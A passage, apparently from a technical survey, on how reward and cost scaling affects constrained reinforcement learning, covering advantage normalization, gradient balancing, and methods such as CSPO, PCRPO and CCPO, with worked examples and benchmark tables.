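where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation across the 48 rollouts at that step. The floor φ_t is a small multiple of the average size of G_t, plus a constant.

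A-GRPO uses separate denominators because early returns-to-go include thousands of rewards and late ones only a few. If the rewards at different steps were independent and equally variable, the spread at the first step would be 60 times the spread at the last. Dividing everything by a single standard deviation would leave the final step's advantages with a spread of about 0.024 or less, whereas A-GRPO's normalization makes it 1 wherever the floor does not apply. The difference is smaller in practice because every return-to-go includes the penalty for the final violation. If that penalty accounts for most of the variation, the spread is similar at all steps and the two methods give nearly the same results.

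A-GRPO adds the penalty before it normalizes, so this is joint standardization, and λ can cancel here too. For example, near the end of a drive, the remaining rewards may be almost the same in all rollouts, so that only the penalty differs. The floor can prevent the cancellation. Suppose every rollout has a remaining reward of −10 and the floor is 1% of the average size of the return-to-go, or about 0.1. If λ is so small that the penalties have a spread of 0.01, the advantages have a spread of 0.1 instead of 1, and doubling λ doubles it. The floor also stops trivial differences from producing large updates when a policy's rollouts have become nearly identical. However, adding a constant to every reward changes the average size of the returns, and therefore the floor.

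After normalizing, A-GRPO adds ranking terms that favor rollouts that meet the constraint and penalize the others according to how much they violate it. A-GRPO does no further division after adding these terms, so their strength relative to the advantages stays fixed, and λ does not affect them.

Over the last fifth of training, an average of 75.4% of A-GRPO's rollouts met the constraint (four seeds), compared with 27.4% of PPO-Lagrangian's (three seeds). A-GRPO's average return was within 3.7% of the best return that a planner with full knowledge of the vehicle achieved. But the two methods differ in much more than normalization. A-GRPO also uses the ranking terms, has no critic, and follows a schedule that makes the policy less random late in training.

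The multiplier λ stayed near its cap of 350 almost throughout, so the penalty was effectively fixed. λ falls only when all 48 rollouts in a batch meet the constraint. If each rollout does so independently 75% of the time, all 48 will do so with a probability of about one in a million. Rownak and colleagues varied λ with a single seed and found that 39.8% of rollouts met the constraint at 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000, so λ did not cancel out overall.

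Further tests varied the ranking weights, the number of rollouts, the length of training and several other settings. None replaced the separate denominators with a single one or removed the floor, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the normalization.

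## Balancing the reward and cost gradients

A program can also rescale the gradients just before they update the policy, leaving the rewards, costs and advantages unchanged. Stooke and colleagues introduced this method alongside PID control so that one set of controller gains could work across tasks and throughout a run.

### The ratio β

In each iteration the program computes the reward gradient and the cost gradient separately and divides their lengths:

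β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

It then updates the policy with

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

Multiplying the cost gradient by β gives it the same length as the reward gradient, so the two have equal influence at λ = 1, and the penalty is three times as strong as the reward at λ = 3. Stooke and colleagues smooth β with a moving average that keeps 90% of the previous value at each iteration. After a sudden change in the true ratio of the two lengths, the smoothed β takes 22 iterations to cover 90% of the difference.

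The effective penalty weight in the original units is w = βλ. Multiplying rewards by ρ and costs by a multiplies β by ρ/a, the factor by which λ\* would otherwise have to change. The same λ therefore gives the same w regardless of the units used for rewards and costs.

The fork with a short and a long route shows how balancing the gradients differs from standardizing the advantages. With exact gradients, β is 5 for the small gap, 1 for the large gap and 5 for the random hazards, so the robot is indifferent between the routes at λ = 1 in all three cases. With separate standardization, it was indifferent at λ = 5 for the random hazards. The exact gradient removes this difference because it averages over the hazards' randomness.

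### The reward-rescaling experiment

Stooke and colleagues also ran their test, which multiplies rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, with and without β. Their main example is a point robot that navigates to goals with a cost limit of 25, an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1. Without β, multiplying the rewards by 10 affected learning much as dividing the gains by 10 would, and dividing the rewards by 10 had the opposite effect. With β, the curves of cost, return and λ were nearly the same at all three reward scales.

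A second set of runs used integral control alone, without balancing. Learning behavior was the same with a gain of 0.1 for rewards multiplied by 10, 0.01 for the original rewards, and 0.001 for rewards divided by 10. This confirms that the reward scale affected learning through the gains. Stooke and colleagues repeated the comparison on a harder task, with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, and balancing again made the curves roughly the same.

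The agreement need not be exact, because larger rewards still make the combined gradient larger and increase the reward critic's errors in the layers it shares with the policy. The experiment changed only the reward scale.

Stooke and colleagues also tried a version that compares changes in behavior, because a large change in the network's weights may barely alter what the robot does. It makes two trial updates from the current policy π, one using only the reward and one using only the cost. Their results are the policies π_R and π_C, and the ratio is

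β_KL = D(π, π_R)/D(π, π_C),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This version also reduced the effect of the reward scale, but the curves were less uniform than with gradient lengths.

One possible reason is that, for small updates, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step size. With plain gradient steps, multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies β_KL by 100, although the penalty only needs to grow by a factor of 10. Taking the square root would correct this. With Adam, the trial steps hardly depend on the reward scale, so β_KL may barely change.

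### Cost units still affect λ

The method of Stooke and colleagues is only partly invariant to the relative scale of reward and cost, though they describe it as invariant. The dual update still uses the raw violation, so multiplying the costs and the limit by *a* makes λ move *a* times as far. Like separate standardization, balancing removes ρ and one factor of *a* from the *a*²/ρ law.

The table shows the robot's first update with η = 0.01, assuming β = 0.4 in the original units. The last two columns give the length of the penalty gradient divided by the length of the reward gradient.

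| Version of the robot's task | λ after one update | Ratio without balancing | Ratio with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Rewards divided by 10 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Rewards times 10 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Costs and limit times 10 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

The remedies are the same as with separate standardization, namely dividing η (or all three PID gains) by 10 or updating λ with Adam.

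Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use the cost gradient's length in a way that has the opposite strengths. When the policy exceeds its limit, their method adds a correction to the ordinary penalty:

−α(J_C − d)∇J_C/‖∇J_C‖².

If the cost changed linearly with the policy's weights, a full step of this size would remove a share α of the violation. With a violation of 25, a cost gradient of length 5 and α = 0.3, the correction has length 0.3 × 25/5 = 1.5. If the costs are ten times larger, the length is still 0.3 × 250/50 = 1.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the reward gradient ten times longer but leaves the correction unchanged, so the correction becomes weaker relative to the reward gradient. The method also keeps an ordinary multiplier, which still follows the a²/ρ law.

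In the point robot's goal task, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. The evidence for dividing by the squared gradient is weaker, because APPO, a similar method without that division, earned 23.1, and its confidence interval overlaps with CSPO's.

### Weak and noisy gradients

If no episode in a batch contains a violation and the cost critic predicts zero everywhere, the cost gradient is zero and β is undefined. More often, small errors in the critic's predictions produce a tiny gradient in a random direction, which balancing scales up to the length of the reward gradient.

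Noise also changes the meaning of λ. In a network with many weights, random noise is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so a true cost gradient of length s and noise of length n give a measured gradient of length about √(s² + n²). The next table assumes λ = 1 and a noise-free reward gradient of length 1.

| Case | True cost gradient | Noise | β | True part after balancing | Noise after balancing |
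|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Large batch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Batch 100 times smaller | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Almost safe policy | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Without scaling, the noise for the almost safe policy would have been only a hundredth as long as the reward gradient. In the small batch, most of the penalty is noise, and the penalty's useful part is a tenth of what λ = 1 implies. Raising λ to 10 would restore the useful part but make the noise ten times as long as the reward gradient. The right λ can therefore change with the batch size, even if the task and its units stay the same.

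Gradient noise may help explain why the multipliers that Spoor and colleagues estimated with balanced gradients span a sixfold range. Balancing gives the reward and cost gradients the same measured length, but part of each length is noise. The true gradients cancel when λ equals the fraction of the reward gradient's measured length that is signal, divided by the same fraction for the cost gradient. If those fractions were 0.4 and 0.1, λ would be 4.

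Smoothing can worsen the effect of a single near-zero cost gradient. Suppose β is normally 0.5, but in one batch the cost gradient is 1,000 times shorter than usual, so β jumps to 500. If the program averages β itself, smoothing gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 500 = 50.45. The next batch's normal cost gradient gets about 90 times its usual weight, and β takes 44 iterations after the spike to fall below 1. Averaging the reward and cost gradients' lengths separately before dividing them would raise β only to about 0.56. Setting a minimum for the cost gradient's length also helps, but this minimum has units, so it has to change with a.

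Belouadah and colleagues have the same problem, because their correction grows without limit if the cost gradient shrinks while the violation stays the same. They therefore clip and smooth the weight, and they acknowledge that sparse or discontinuous costs can make it less effective.

A weak reward gradient causes the opposite problem, because β then shrinks the penalty. If the robot has not yet found any goal, or has already reached the highest return it can, ∇J_R may be close to zero while the robot is far over its cost limit. Raising λ cannot help if β is exactly zero. Noise usually keeps β above zero, and Adam can restore the size of the steps. However, those steps then partly follow the noise in the reward gradient.

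### Gradients that point the same way

When the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction, the changes that raise return fastest also raise cost fastest. At λ = 1, the balanced gradients then cancel, regardless of the size of the reward. If the short route at the fork earned 100 instead of 1, β would be 100 times larger, and training would still not push the robot toward either route.

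The best constrained policy satisfies this condition, but so does every other policy with the best return for its cost, whether that cost is 10 or 40. Equal gradient lengths therefore do not identify the right trade-off, and only the dual update can do so, because it compares the cost with the limit.

Balancing also changes how λ controls the cost. In the simple model of the robot, the average cost settled at 50 − 62.5w without balancing, so each w had its own cost level. That model corresponds to a return whose slope is (50 − x)/62.5 at cost x. With balancing, each batch changes the cost by

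(50 − x)(1 − λ)/5.

The cost now keeps rising toward 50 if λ is below 1 and keeps falling if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it does not change. The multiplier sets the direction and speed of movement along the trade-off, rather than how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

Balancing removes the damping from the model's oscillations. With plain integral control, η = 0.01, a starting cost of 30 and λ = 1, the cost falls to about 19, returns to 30 after 28 batches and repeats the cycle. In a real network with many weights, curvature in other directions can provide some damping. The proportional term of PI control provides it directly, which is a good reason to combine PI control with balancing.

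Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the learned multiplier with a rule that handles this case explicitly. Their practical algorithm scales both gradients to length 1, giving r̂ for reward and ĉ for cost. Apart from small stabilizing constants, the update is

r̂ − [cos θ + k(J_C − d)]ĉ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients and k is a constant. The cosine term removes the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ = 1 and only −k(J_C − d)ĉ remains, which moves the cost toward the limit from either side. This is the balanced update, without its division by 1 + λ, at λ = 1 + k(J_C − d), so it amounts to proportional control around 1.

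The violation is still in raw units, so multiplying costs and the limit by 10 makes this pull ten times stronger unless the violation reaches the algorithm's cap. The reward scale has almost no effect on the update. The update also pushes a policy below its limit toward higher cost, even when that would not raise the return. This is harmful if the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit. Fan and colleagues exclude that case from their argument for seeking the boundary. Their convergence proof also assumes that the cost gradient never vanishes. They tested the method on a single navigation task, where it earned more reward than two baselines and kept its cost closer to the limit.

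### A limit on policy change for each objective

Another approach measures influence by how far each objective may change the policy. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, train a critic Q_k for each objective k, such as speed or low energy use, and then improve the policy in two steps:

1. For each objective, the algorithm computes a new action distribution q_k, proportional to π exp(Q_k/T_k). It chooses the temperature T_k so that the average KL divergence between q_k and the current policy π stays within a limit ε_k.
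2. It fits one new policy to all these distributions, with a further limit on the total change.

An objective with a larger ε_k has more influence, and one with ε_k = 0 has none. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their values for one objective are 1 and 0. With ε_k = 0.01, the temperature is about 3.5 and the better action gets a probability of 57%. If the values are 20 and 0, the temperature rises to about 70 and the probability is still 57%.

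Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale in a problem with three actions and two objectives by multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20. Their method learned the same policies as before. A method that used a weighted sum of the rewards switched to the best action for the first objective, even when the weights favored the second.

A harder test trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy. With the energy penalty multiplied by 10, the weighted-sum policies no longer ran well, but the policies with separate limits did. The researchers trained many policies with different preferences and measured the area of the reward–penalty plane that each set covered relative to a poor reference policy, so a larger area is better. Separate limits reached 6.9 × 10⁷, compared with 2.6 × 10⁷ for weighted sums. With the original penalty, the areas were much closer,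 at 5.9 × 10⁶ and 5.0 × 10⁶. (The reference policy was different, so only the areas at the same penalty scale are comparable.)

The reward and cost scales do not affect the preferences in this method, except through errors in the critics. This scale invariance has the same drawback as a balanced gradient. If an objective's values differ by only 0.001, and only because of critic error, the temperature falls until that error changes the policy as much as a real difference would.

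The method also sets no limit on the final policy's cost. The ε_k determine only how strongly each objective influences an update. A designer could adjust the cost objective's ε_k according to the violation, but an adjustment proportional to the raw violation would again depend on the units of cost.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

Gradient manipulation methods change the directions of the gradients as well as their lengths. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces one such method, PCRPO, which removes the conflicting parts of the reward and safety gradients and averages what is left with equal weights. The result still depends on scale. For example, if the gradients are 120° apart and the safety gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient, the final update gives the safety direction 1.75 times the weight of the reward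 direction.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, weight each part by the inverse of its original gradient's length. Their method, CCPO, uses a reward gradient of length p and a gradient of length q that points toward lower risk. Let r̂ and ŝ be the corresponding directions and ψ the angle between them. When ψ exceeds 90°, removing the opposing parts leaves

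p(r̂ − cos ψ ŝ) and q(ŝ − cos ψ r̂).

CCPO multiplies these by q/(p + q) and p/(p + q) and adds them, which gives

[pq/(p + q)](1 − cos ψ)(r̂ + ŝ).

This points exactly halfway between the two original gradients, in the same direction as Stooke and colleagues' balanced gradient at λ = 1, applied to risk instead of cost. With these weights, removing the conflicting parts therefore changes only the length of the step. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, such an update both raises the return and lowers the risk, whatever the ratio of p to q.

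Scale still matters in other parts of CCPO. When the gradients do not conflict, CCPO adds them with a fixed weight on the safety gradient, so rescaling either one changes the direction of the sum. The step length also depends on p and q through the factor pq/(p + q), which rises from 0.50 to 0.91 if p stays at 1 and q goes from 1 to 10.

The risk signal also depends on scale. CCPO combines the sizes of all violations into a number H and converts it to 1 − exp(−ϖH), where ϖ is a constant. With ϖ = 1, the signal is 0.10 at H = 0.1 but 0.99995 at H = 10. If a change from meters to centimeters raises H that much, moderate and severe violations produce almost the same signal unless the designer also adjusts ϖ.

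CCPO guards against very weak gradients. If only one gradient is longer than a fixed threshold, CCPO uses that one alone. If the two are almost exactly opposed, it follows the safety gradient. The threshold depends on the units, and noise just above it can still influence the update as much as the reward does.

Hao and colleagues compared the methods on four navigation tasks with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of episodes with violations, followed by the average return.

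| Robot | CCPO | PCRPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9%, 23.7 | 42.8%, 22.0 | 46.5%, 19.3 |
| Car | 0.5%, 28.6 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 48.5%, 25.8 |
| Four-legged | 0.3%, 25.1 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 |
| Racecar | 4.5%, 13.9 | 6.6%, 15.2 | 17.6%, 3.3 |

CCPO had the fewest violations of the three methods in every task and the highest return in all but the racecar task. But comparing violation rates puts PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, because it lets the average cost rise to a limit while CCPO always tries to reduce risk. CCPO also learns from a different safety signal than PCRPO, so the comparison does not show how much of CCPO's advantage comes from weighting the gradients by their inverse lengths.
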